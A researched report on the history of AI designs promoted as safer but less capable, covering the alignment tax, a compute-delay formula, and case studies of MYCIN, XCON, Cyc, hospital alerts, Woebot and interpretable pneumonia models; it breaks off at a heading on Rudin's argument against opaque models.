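# What became of AI designs promoted as safer but less capable

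## What the comparison covers and how the cost of safety is measured

Since the 1970s, AI researchers have proposed designs that people can understand, check or contain more easily than the most capable systems of the day. The oldest are programs that reason from rules written by human experts. Later proposals include statistical models small enough to read, systems that join a neural network to formal logic, research programmes that aim at mathematical proofs of good behaviour, and AI that answers questions but takes no actions. Two newer approaches, developed for the large language models that now dominate the field, are having a model reason in steps that people can read and training it on human judgements of its answers. Most of these designs gave up some capability, meaning the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can do. Developers abandoned some of the designs and made others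 standard.

The comparison includes a design if its promoters claimed it was easier to understand, check or contain than its rivals, and if it was less capable than them or became so as they improved. Both conditions are easier to apply now than they were at the time. Expert systems, which are programs built from hand-written rules, are an awkward case because their builders sold them as understandable, and people called them safe only later. Describing them as the safe option that lost would wrongly imply that most of their builders had promoted them as safe.

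Hindsight also skews the choice of cases. If a design promoted as safer also turns out to be more useful, it becomes standard practice, and within a few years people stop thinking of it as a safety design. A list drawn up afterwards will tend to miss such designs and overstate how often safety reduces capability. This report includes alignment training, which made models more useful in some measurements, partly to offset this bias. It can't offset all of it, so the share of these designs that failed is a poor estimate of the next proposal's chance of failing.

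### The alignment tax

AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money or time a safe AI system takes, or the capability it loses, compared with an unsafe one. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The tax is negative if the safety work also makes the system more useful.

Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a talk that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave in August 2019 at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* also credits Yudkowsky with the idea, and Christiano with popularizing it.

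In *Aligning adds time*, Yudkowsky (2017) had earlier estimated how much longer a careful AI project would take. Yudkowsky imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep a better than 25 percent chance of success, while the other takes every shortcut. Yudkowsky proposed that the careful project will normally take at least 50 percent longer, or two years longer, whichever is less. The supporting examples came mostly from ordinary engineering. NASA has written almost bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line, and most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. Yudkowsky also listed delays specific to AI, such as building a second system to inspect the first, or waiting for a person to approve every major action. The 50 percent figure is a judgement and was not measured on AI projects.

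Christiano's version of the tax was too narrow for a history of safer designs. The overview slide in his *AI alignment landscape* (2019) separated the problem of making an AI system try to do what its operators want from the problem of making it competent, and applied the tax only to the first. An expert system or a short statistical formula does not try to do anything, and its users give something up to be able to follow how it works. Applying the term to such programs stretches it, though the sacrifices are of the same kinds.

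LessWrong's entry *Alignment tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With a maximal tax, alignment destroys all performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no system. The entry says reality is likely to fall somewhere between, and Christiano distinguished two responses to that middle ground. The first is to "pay the tax", by persuading individual developers to accept the loss of performance or helping a group of them to accept it together. The second is to reduce the tax, either by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align faster than others, or by making the algorithms everybody uses easier to align. Expert systems and their successors were a different kind of machine for developers to adopt, while alignment training modified the machines they already had.

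### Training and performance competitiveness

The total cost of safety is a poor guide to whether anyone will accept it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) judged each proposal on whether it would produce an aligned system and on two kinds of competitiveness. Hubinger included competitiveness, reasoning that doing nothing is also quite safe but helps nobody.

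Training competitiveness is whether developers can build the safer version with about as much effort and computing power as the alternative. Hubinger framed this as a race, asking whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing its lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished product does the jobs that people want advanced AI to do.

Imitative amplification, one of the eleven proposals, shows how a design could be competitive on training but not on performance. A person answers questions with the help of a model, developers train the model to imitate the two working together, and the cycle repeats. Hubinger thought that training a model to imitate human language would probably be competitive for tasks such as general decision-making but not for fine motor control. The system's performance depends on whether people can always break a hard problem into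 easier ones. If some problems need a sudden insight that no group of people answering smaller questions can reproduce, the finished system will fail at them, even if training it took few resources.

In the online discussion of Hubinger's paper, one commenter doubted that the two criteria differ, because they expected more training to keep improving the result of every proposal on the list. A weak finished system would then just be undertrained, and both complaints would be about how efficiently a method turns training resources into performance. Someone replied that most training setups level off, as the playing strength of DeepMind's game program AlphaZero did, and need new ideas to improve further. The response was that this is true of a single model but not of a family of similar ones, since GPT-3 presumably cost more to train than GPT-2 and was better. Another participant pointed out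 a simpler difference: a developer pays for training once, but pays to run the system for as long as people use it.

The idea that more training always helps fits designs that need a lot of compute but scale up, but it is a poor fit for designs that leave out an ability on purpose. For example, no amount of training will let a system that only answers questions book a flight.

Other writers have divided the cost of safety differently. Two months before Hubinger's paper, Kokotajlo's *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020) separated performance, cost and date. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that cost and date together roughly amount to training competitiveness, because the commenter expected the cost of creating a system to matter more than the cost of operating it. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), by Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave running costs more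 weight. It distinguished lost performance, the expense of development, and the delay before release, and proposed measuring lost performance by the extra compute a model needs at the time of use to recover it.

Suppose an aligned model matches its unaligned counterpart only if it writes two answers to every question and keeps the better one. It uses twice the compute, so the tax is 100 percent. If it needs four answers, but only on a tenth of its tasks, the total rises from 1 to 1.3 and the tax is 30 percent. (Leike's post gives 40, which forgets that the model would have written one of the four answers anyway.)

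### From a compute multiple to a delay

Where extra compute does buy back the lost performance, a single number can express the tax. Say that a safer design needs *k* times as much compute as its rival for equal performance. Say also that effective compute, which is the raw quantity multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, grows *g*-fold a year. The rival reaches some level of performance today. The safer design reaches the same level once effective compute has grown by a factor of *k*, which takes *L* years, where *g* to the power *L* equals *k*. Taking logarithms gives the delay:

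*L* = ln *k* / ln *g*

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast better algorithms alone had been reducing the compute needed for a given capability. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests) on one scale of capability and difficulty. They then measured how far capability rises with training compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with a single training recipe, and used that slope to calculate the rate of reduction. Their central estimate was about sixfold a year. With *g* = 6, a design that needs 10 times the compute trails by about 1.3 years, and one that needs 1,000 times the compute trails by about 3.9 years.

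The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1 (no progress) to 50 depending on the Llama family. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post on large language models, compares three figures that are all near three- or fourfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year from the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025. The delay depends on the logarithm of *g*, so a twentyfold increase in *g*, from 3 to 60, changes the delay by a factor of less than four.

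Developers also buy more and better chips every year, which shortens the delay further. On the capability scale used by Ho and colleagues, a tenfold cut in compute lowers a model's score by about 0.39 units, the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1-mini at its high setting. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year from all causes. A design that needs ten times the compute would therefore be delayed by roughly 0.7 years, as if effective compute were growing about 26-fold a year.

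| Annual growth in effective compute | Basis | Delay if *k* = 10 | Delay if *k* = 100 | Delay if *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Low estimates, algorithms only | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, algorithms only | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 26-fold | Calculated from Ho and colleagues, all causes | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, highest estimate | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

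A tax on running costs can also be expressed as a delay, using the rate at which prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year through hardware, algorithms and market forces combined. At that rate, a system that costs ten times as much to run as its rival would reach the rival's present price in 1 to 1.4 years.

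The formula also quantifies Hubinger's idea of a lead. At *g* = 6, a team that is a year ahead keeps first place with a tax of up to sixfold, and a team six months ahead keeps it with a tax of up to about 2.4-fold. Yudkowsky's two-year delay corresponds to a 36-fold tax.

A short delay may still be intolerable. Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch suppliers easily. At *g* = 6, that tax amounts to a delay of less than three weeks. But rivals keep improving, so the safer product stays that far behind, and whether developers accept this depends on what their competitors do.

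All of these numbers depend on three assumptions: the safer design benefits from the same algorithmic improvements as its rival, it attracts the same investment, and compute is the scarce resource. The first is doubtful if most researchers are improving the rival. The third does not hold for expert systems, where the scarce resource was human experts' time, which does not get six times cheaper every year. The formula is therefore a better guide to recent designs than to the oldest ones.

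### Taxes that stay fixed and taxes that grow

If *k* is constant and growth is steady, the safer design stays a fixed time behind its rival, say 1.3 years, and eventually does everything the rival does now.

The delay grows if *k* rises with scale. For example, if *g* = 6 and *k* doubles each time the rival's compute grows tenfold, each tenfold rise takes about 1.3 years and adds nearly five months to the delay. The safer design still improves, but at roughly 77 percent of its rival's pace, so the gap widens without limit. A method that needs little extra compute on a small model may still follow this pattern, and one measurement at one size cannot rule it out. In the extreme case, the safer design levels off, as AlphaZero's playing strength did. No amount of compute can then raise it above its ceiling, so the delay in reaching any higher level is infinite.

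Some costs, by contrast, stay about the same as models grow, so they become a smaller share of the budget. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3 itself, and thought that a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar effort. A high percentage tax can also be bearable when it applies to a small part of the budget. In another of Leike's examples, AI systems do the alignment research for the next generation of models, and this research would cost 1 percent of that generation's development budget before tax. A 1,000 percent tax would raise that to only 11 percent. Leike added that the taxes compound if each new generation carries a larger performance tax than the last.

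### Four outcomes

Each design falls into one of four categories, based on what developers eventually did with it. A design is *displaced* if they abandoned it. It has a *niche* if they kept it for limited uses, typically where a mistake has serious consequences or a regulator wants an explanation. It is *absorbed* if it survives as a component of the dominant systems, the kind of AI that most developers build and most users choose at a given time. It is *adopted* if it became standard practice.

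A design can move between headings over the decades, and its parts can end up under different ones. Absorption is the hardest outcome to score because a component can survive inside a larger system even though the original safety argument no longer applies. A proof checker, for example, still checks proofs, but the system around it may be as opaque as any other.

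## Expert systems: rules written by hand

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University began in the spring of 1972, is the best documented of the early expert systems. It recommended antibiotics for patients with blood infections or meningitis, often before a laboratory had identified the microbe. In the *Preface* to a 1984 book they edited about the project, Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe described MYCIN as a test of whether rules were enough for "the high performance, flexibility, and understandability" they wanted from a program that advises experts.

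### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives one of the rules in full: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test that sorts bacteria into two groups) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*, a genus that includes one cause of meningitis. The finished program held about 450 such rules and about 1,000 other facts in tables.

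MYCIN applied its rules by backward chaining, working from a question back to the facts that would settle it. In an example from the same paper, one rule for identifying an organism requires the organism's category, so finding the category becomes a new goal. Under another rule, an organism probably belongs to the family that includes *E. coli* if it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital. MYCIN has already established the first three conditions, but no rule can establish the last one, so the program asks the doctor.

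The 0.8 in these rules is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how much the evidence should lower or raise belief in the conclusion. A rule with several conditions is only as strong as its weakest condition. In the example, MYCIN has a certainty of 0.8 that the organism can grow with or without oxygen. If the other conditions are certain, the rule passes on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. When two rules support the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, the program combines them as

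*x* + *y*(1 − *x*)

Two rules at 0.6 and 0.4 combine to give 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. The second rule adds 40 percent of the gap between 0.6 and 1, so the total can approach 1 but not pass it.

In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Heckerman worked out what this formula assumes. Let λ be the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true, divided by its probability if the conclusion is false, and set the certainty factor to 1 − 1/λ. In probability theory, the λ values of independent pieces of evidence are multiplied. A factor of 0.6 corresponds to λ = 2.5 and a factor of 0.4 to λ = 1.67. Their product is 4.17, which gives a combined factor of 1 − 1/4.17, again 0.76. So the formula is ordinary probability, but it is only right if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false.

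Evidence often isn't independent. Heckerman gave the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died at Chernobyl, all based on the same telephone interview. Three reports with a factor of 0.5 each would combine to 0.875, although together they justify no more than 0.5. MYCIN's builders knew about the problem and left it to rule writers to spot overlapping evidence and adjust the numbers.

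It did little harm in MYCIN's own field. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, describes a 1979 test in which William Clancey and Greg Cooper, two members of the group, rounded every certainty factor to a coarser scale and reran ten cases. When the only positive values left were 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three. One antibiotic kills many kinds of bacteria, so a doctor can choose the right drug even after misidentifying the organism. Such errors would have done more harm in a field that needed a single correct diagnosis.

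### The WHY and HOW commands

A doctor could answer any of MYCIN's questions by typing WHY. If the question was whether the infection had been acquired in a hospital, the program printed the rule it was trying to apply, separating the conditions it had established from the one it was asking about. Typing WHY again showed the rule that needed the organism's category, which the first rule would help determine. The HOW command explained conclusions the program had already reached. If the doctor asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it identified the rule it had used. If the doctor asked about the gram stain, it reported that the doctor had supplied the result. To produce these explanations, the program needed only a record of the rules it had tried and templates for turning them into English.

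The commands grew out of a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that Shortliffe added a command to display the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the group then realised that an English version would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Major Lessons from This Work*, recalled assuming that physicians would not consult MYCIN if they had to "treat the program as an unexaminable source of expertise". Doctors are also morally and legally responsible for what they prescribe, so they have to understand advice before acting on it. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* lists an original design requirement that the program give enough of its reasoning for the doctor to "decide whether to follow the recommendation". This is close to a modern safety argument, although the builders presented it as a way to get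 doctors to accept the program.

These explanations showed the actual rule the program had used, which many later explanations do not. But an accurate rule can still explain very little. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1983) discusses a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and discolours developing teeth, but the rule didn't include this reason, so WHY could not give it. The explanation taught students only that the rule existed, and doctors who already knew the reason didn't need it. The group had hoped to use the same rules to teach students, but found that it couldn't.

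The numbers were opaque too. A rule about burn patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, partly because that bacterium is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The certainty factor therefore combined how likely the infection was with how dangerous it would be to miss, and nobody reading the rule could separate the two. When people asked why the group had not published its rules for doctors to read, Buchanan and Shortliffe answered, "They are not readable as text, nor were they intended to be." A person could follow one consultation at a time without understanding the program as a whole.

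### The blinded evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose the cases from hospital records, and the researchers wrote a summary of each. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each recommended treatment based on these summaries. The researchers added the treatment the patients had received, making ten prescriptions per case.

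Eight outside specialists then rated all 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the rater thought it equivalent to their own choice or a reasonable alternative to it.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases accepted by most raters (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable microbe |
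|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

Disagreement among the raters helps explain why even MYCIN, the best prescriber, scored only 65 percent. In one case, four raters would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, so the study supports the claim that it was about as good as specialists at this task, but not that it was better. MYCIN was therefore not the less capable option in its narrow field at the time.

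However, the study covered only ten cases, and many of the researchers had built the program. It also didn't test the program with doctors entering the cases themselves, because the researchers ran the consultations from prepared summaries.

### Why doctors never used it

The group had planned to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and by late 1978 they were keeping the program only for demonstrations and student projects. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives the fullest account of the decision. MYCIN worked, and a clinical trial would have taken relatively little extra effort, but its builders expected doctors to reject it for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice.

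The main reason was time. A consultation involved typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, which could take 30 minutes to an hour when the shared computer was busy. The doctor first had to find a free terminal and log on, then copy laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers. Telephoning a specialist was easier. Most physicians were also satisfied with how they chose antibiotics, even though studies had found frequent errors.

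MYCIN's builders mentioned legal liability as a reason why doctors need explanations, but not as a reason for shelving the program, though people sometimes blame liability for its fate. The group's next system, ONCOCIN, advised on chemotherapy, where a mistake can be just as serious, and oncologists at a Stanford clinic used it in limited service from May 1981. Its rules came largely from written treatment plans. A session took five to seven minutes and replaced a paper form that the doctor would have had to fill in anyway. This suggests that data entry and workflow were bigger obstacles than liability, though the comparison isn't clean, since oncologists had helped to design ONCOCIN.

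A narrow scope mattered mostly when a system also took a lot of effort to use. PUFF, another descendant of MYCIN, only interpreted tests of lung function, which is a narrower job than treating infections. But it took its data straight from the instruments, and reading lung tests became one of the few clinical uses of rule-based systems. MYCIN took up to an hour of a doctor's time to help with two kinds of infection. Extending it would have required more medical expertise, but two of its experts were leaving Stanford and the medical funding had ended. The researchers admitted that they had also lost enthusiasm and wanted to work on the program's computer-science problems in a new setting.

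Making MYCIN understandable added very little to the effort of using it, because an opaque program at the same terminal would have needed the same typing. In a survey the group ran in 1980, physicians ranked the ability to explain advice above every other requirement. MYCIN could explain its advice and matched specialists in a blinded test, but it still went unused.

### XCON and the cost of growth

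Expert systems did better in business. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers in so many combinations that its staff often left a necessary cable or cabinet out of an order. After DEC failed to write a conventional program to check the orders, the AI researcher John McDermott built a rule-based one, which DEC put to work in 1981 and called XCON. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, saving about $25 million a year. Teaching notes from the University of Auckland give DEC's own figure as about $40 million a year, against a development cost of "many millions". Both savings figures are second-hand, but either would explain why other companies wanted expert systems.

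A mistake by XCON meant a missing cable. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, thought nearly all the successes of rule-based systems had come outside medicine because businesses could use a program that was often right, while doctors treating the seriously ill needed one that was almost never wrong.

XCON was hard to maintain. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reported that it had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. Wright (1993) cited a DEC estimate of 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, DEC's staff were revising ten to twelve rules every working day to keep up with the company's products. XCON still performed well, but it became increasingly hard to change, and DEC designed a new programming language to rewrite it in.

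In practice, as Schwartz and colleagues pointed out, whoever writes a rule has to anticipate how it will interact with every other, even though each rule is in principle a separate piece of knowledge that anyone can add or correct without touching the rest. MYCIN's 450 rules form about 100,000 pairs and XCON's 6,200 form about 19 million, so XCON has 14 times as many rules but 190 times as many possible interactions. Most pairs never interact, and good organisation helps, but the work of checking can still grow faster than the program.

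As early as 1976, Jan Aikins, a member of the MYCIN group at Stanford, wondered in an email to colleagues whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming the performance of the existing rules.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Writing the initial rules was also slow, because experts can usually decide a case but can't list the rules they follow. MYCIN's builders found it "totally useless" to ask their medical colleagues for everything they knew. Instead, they discussed difficult patients, asked the experts to justify each decision, and turned the justifications into rules. They then ran the program on more cases and corrected it when the experts disagreed with the result. This took many hours from the expert and from a "knowledge engineer", who translated between the expert and the machine.

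AI researchers call the difficulty of turning experts' knowledge into rules the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The Stanford group tried to reduce it by building editing tools that let experts enter rules themselves. The tools worked in simple fields, but in complex ones the experts had even less time. The group also considered having a program read medical journals, but concluded that preparing the articles would take as much thought as writing the rules. The finished rules also went out of date. Within five years after work on MYCIN ended, a new generation of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections.

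Expert systems boomed despite the bottleneck. Wyatt, of University College London, credited the MYCIN group with starting much of the boom by publishing what it had learned and distributing EMYCIN, a version of the program without the medical rules, so that others could add their own. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, describe an industry that grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, then shrank as companies failed to deliver what they had promised. They attribute this failure to systems that were hard to build and maintain, handled uncertainty poorly, and could not learn from experience. Hardware also contributed to the slump. Many expert systems ran on expensive computers designed for LISP, and the market for those collapsed in 1987 as cheaper general-purpose workstations caught up.

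Expert systems lost their place as the leading approach to AI well before opaque, learned systems offered a more capable alternative. In the 1980s they competed with ordinary software and with phoning a colleague, and they mostly lost because they were expensive to maintain. Neural networks did not overtake other methods in areas such as image recognition until the 2010s. The computer scientist Richard Sutton later generalised the success of learned systems into a "bitter lesson" about building human knowledge into machines.

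### Cyc and the case for rules as a source of trust

The computer scientist John McCarthy once told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and the program accepted it because nobody writing its rules about antibiotics had thought to rule this out. Douglas Lenat believed that expert systems broke down so easily because they lacked this sort of everyday knowledge. In 1984 he began the Cyc project in Austin, Texas, to write it all down in formal logic.

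Work on Cyc lasted four decades. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Each assertion took only about eight minutes of human effort, but all that work didn't produce the general intelligence that Lenat had hoped for. His company, Cycorp, sold the system for specialised uses, including some in health care.

Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the safety argument for this approach in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). They listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, beginning with explanation, and argued that the chatbots of the time fell short on many of them. A person can inspect every step Cyc took to reach a conclusion and check where each piece of knowledge came from. MYCIN's WHY command allowed similar inspection on a much smaller scale.

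Lenat and Marcus also wrote that a logic expressive enough to capture anything people can say in English makes automatic reasoning far too slow. Most systems therefore use a simpler logic, while Cyc kept the expressive one usable with many specialised shortcuts. They proposed combining a system like Cyc with a language model, so that the system would check the model's answers and the model would help write new knowledge for the system.

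The paper makes a reasonable case that such reasoning is auditable. Its case that the reasoning is competitive is weaker, because it relies on worked examples and includes no direct comparison with language models on a shared test. An auditable argument can also start from a false assertion, which someone would have to find among 30 million.

### Hospital alerts and Woebot

Hand-written rules remain common in hospitals, in a simpler form than MYCIN. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software checks the order against rules about allergies, doses and interactions, and displays a warning if it finds a problem. MYCIN's worst problem was that doctors had to type in the patient's data, which these systems already hold.

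A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug safety alerts. The rules behind these alerts are easy to understand, but a rule that uses little information about the patient fires too often. Many overrides are correct, so the figure doesn't measure harm, but doctors who dismiss warnings all day are likely to dismiss a few that matter.

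Readable rules can also fail without anyone noticing. *Analysis of Clinical Decision Support System Malfunctions* (Wright et al., 2016) describes an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that reminded doctors to test thyroid function in patients taking the heart drug amiodarone. In 2009 the hospital changed its internal code for the drug, and nobody updated the rule. The alert fired less and less often until Adam Wright happened to notice the fault in 2013. Anyone who compared the rule with the current codes could have seen the fault earlier, but no one had a reason to compare them.

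Woebot was a chatbot offered to the public for anxiety or depression. The psychologist Alison Darcy founded the company behind it in 2017. Software interpreted what users typed, but people had written every reply in advance, so the chatbot could not improvise dangerous advice. In a trial that year, Kathleen Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Molly Vierhile assigned 70 young adults to two weeks of either Woebot or an electronic book about depression. Symptoms of depression fell more in the Woebot group, but anxiety did not differ between the groups. The trial was short, and Darcy had a stake in the result.

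About 1.5 million people had used Woebot by the time the company closed it on June 30, 2025. Darcy told the health news site STAT that the main reason was the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's requirements for marketing authorization. Another factor was the arrival of large language models, which the agency did not yet know how to regulate. Woebot was paying to seek approval as a medical product while people could already talk about their problems with general-purpose chatbots, which made no medical claims and did not need approval.

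## Interpretable models for tabular data

By the 1990s a program could learn rules from past cases, so researchers no longer had to get the rules from experts. But a program that learns its own rules can learn a dangerous one without anyone noticing. One remedy is an interpretable model, which is simple or structured enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. These models have done best on tabular data, such as hospital records with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement.

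### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts why the project rejected its most accurate model, a neural network. The measure of accuracy was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the neural network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which multiplies each column by a fixed weight and adds the results. On another dataset the network led by only about 0.02.

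A third method learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the network, but people could read its rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have put patients with asthma in danger.

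The team assumed that the network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but could not find out what else the network had learned. For example, it might have rated pregnant women as low-risk if they also received aggressive treatment. The team therefore chose logistic regression. Its weight for asthma was wrong too, but anyone could change that by hand.

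They were right to worry. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reported that a newer readable model of the pneumonia data showed similar effects for chest pain and heart disease, which the 1990s rule learner had missed. Reading one model is therefore an unreliable way to find the faults in another. More testing on past patients would not have exposed the problem either, because the pattern made predictions about those patients more accurate. Caruana pointed out that an insurer forecasting deaths would want to keep the pattern.

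### Additive models with pairwise terms

The newer model was a generalized additive model with pairwise terms:

*g*(E[*y*]) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here E[*y*] is the predicted probability of death and *x*ⱼ is the patient's value in column *j*. The curve *f*ⱼ turns that value into a score, *f*ᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of columns, and *β*₀ is a baseline. The function *g* converts a probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so the scores can add up to any number while the probability stays between 0 and 1. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line and no pairs of columns are used.

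Statisticians invented additive models in the 1980s and usually fitted them with smooth curves. Caruana and colleagues built theirs from many small decision trees. The program takes one column, fits a small tree to the errors the model still makes, adds the result to that column's curve, then moves to the next column. After many rounds, each curve is made of small steps and can follow sharp bends. The program then ranks every pair of columns by how well it explains the remaining errors, and tests on held-out data determine how many pairs to keep. The pneumonia data had 46 columns and so 1,035 possible pairs. The final model used ten pairs, which brought the total to 56 graphs. Microsoft's version of the method is called the explainable boosting machine, or EBM.

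Each single-column curve is a line graph, with the patient's value along the bottom and the score up the side. In the pneumonia model, patients under 50 score about −0.27 for age, the score reaches zero at about 70, and patients aged 86 score +0.35. A temperature above 41.5°C adds a full point or more, and each point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. A pair of columns appears as a heat map. In the map for age and cancer, risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it was highest for the youngest.

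The graphs can also expose faults in the data. The heart-rate curve looked odd because the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently entered every normal rate as zero. But a curve shows how the model scores patients, not necessarily what causes deaths. The age curve jumps at 67, perhaps because people's habits and insurance change when they retire, and again at 86, which may be chance variation in the sample.

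### Scoring and editing an invented patient

A hypothetical patient is 86 and has asthma and a temperature of 41.6°C. The baseline of −2.20 corresponds to a death rate of about 10 percent. The age and fever scores follow the published curves, the asthma scores are made up, and all other scores are assumed to cancel out.

| | Original model | Asthma graph deleted | Asthma graph redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
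| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Temperature 41.6°C | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Asthma | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Total (log-odds) | −1.10 | −0.85 | −0.60 |
| Probability of death | 25% | 30% | 35% |

The last row is 1/(1 + *e*^(−total)). A doctor who distrusts the asthma graph can delete it, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without retraining the model. Every graph averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not bias the predictions up or down.

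Caruana advised against removing the asthma column before training, because related columns such as chronic lung disease can then absorb part of its effect and make it harder to see. A doctor can instead edit the asthma score in the finished model, but knows only that it should be positive, not how large it should be, because the records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care.

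### The 2015 comparison

Caruana and colleagues compared additive models with opaque ones at predicting pneumonia deaths and, in a larger task, hospital readmission within 30 days.

| Model | Readable | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
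| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs scored highest on pneumonia and trailed boosted trees by 0.0002 on readmission. The table omits the 1990s network, but Caruana later described the new model as equally accurate. Choosing a readable model therefore meant almost no loss of accuracy on these two tasks.

Most of the additive model's lead over logistic regression on pneumonia came from the shape of its curves. For logistic regression, doctors had divided measurements such as age into ranges by hand. When the researchers gave the additive model the same ranges, its score fell by about 0.01, roughly two thirds of its lead.

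The readmission model was much harder to read. It had 3,956 columns and more than 4,000 graphs, so for each of three patients, the paper showed only the six graphs that contributed most to the patient's risk. A doctor could check one prediction this way, much as MYCIN's users could follow one consultation. But a pattern like the asthma one could easily go unnoticed among thousands of graphs.

In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model trained on medical data had learned about half a dozen things that were wrong for its intended use. Many users of the finished models never want to look inside them and would prefer a red, yellow or green light. Most of the safety benefit therefore depends on whoever vets the model before release.

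### Rudin's case against opaque models

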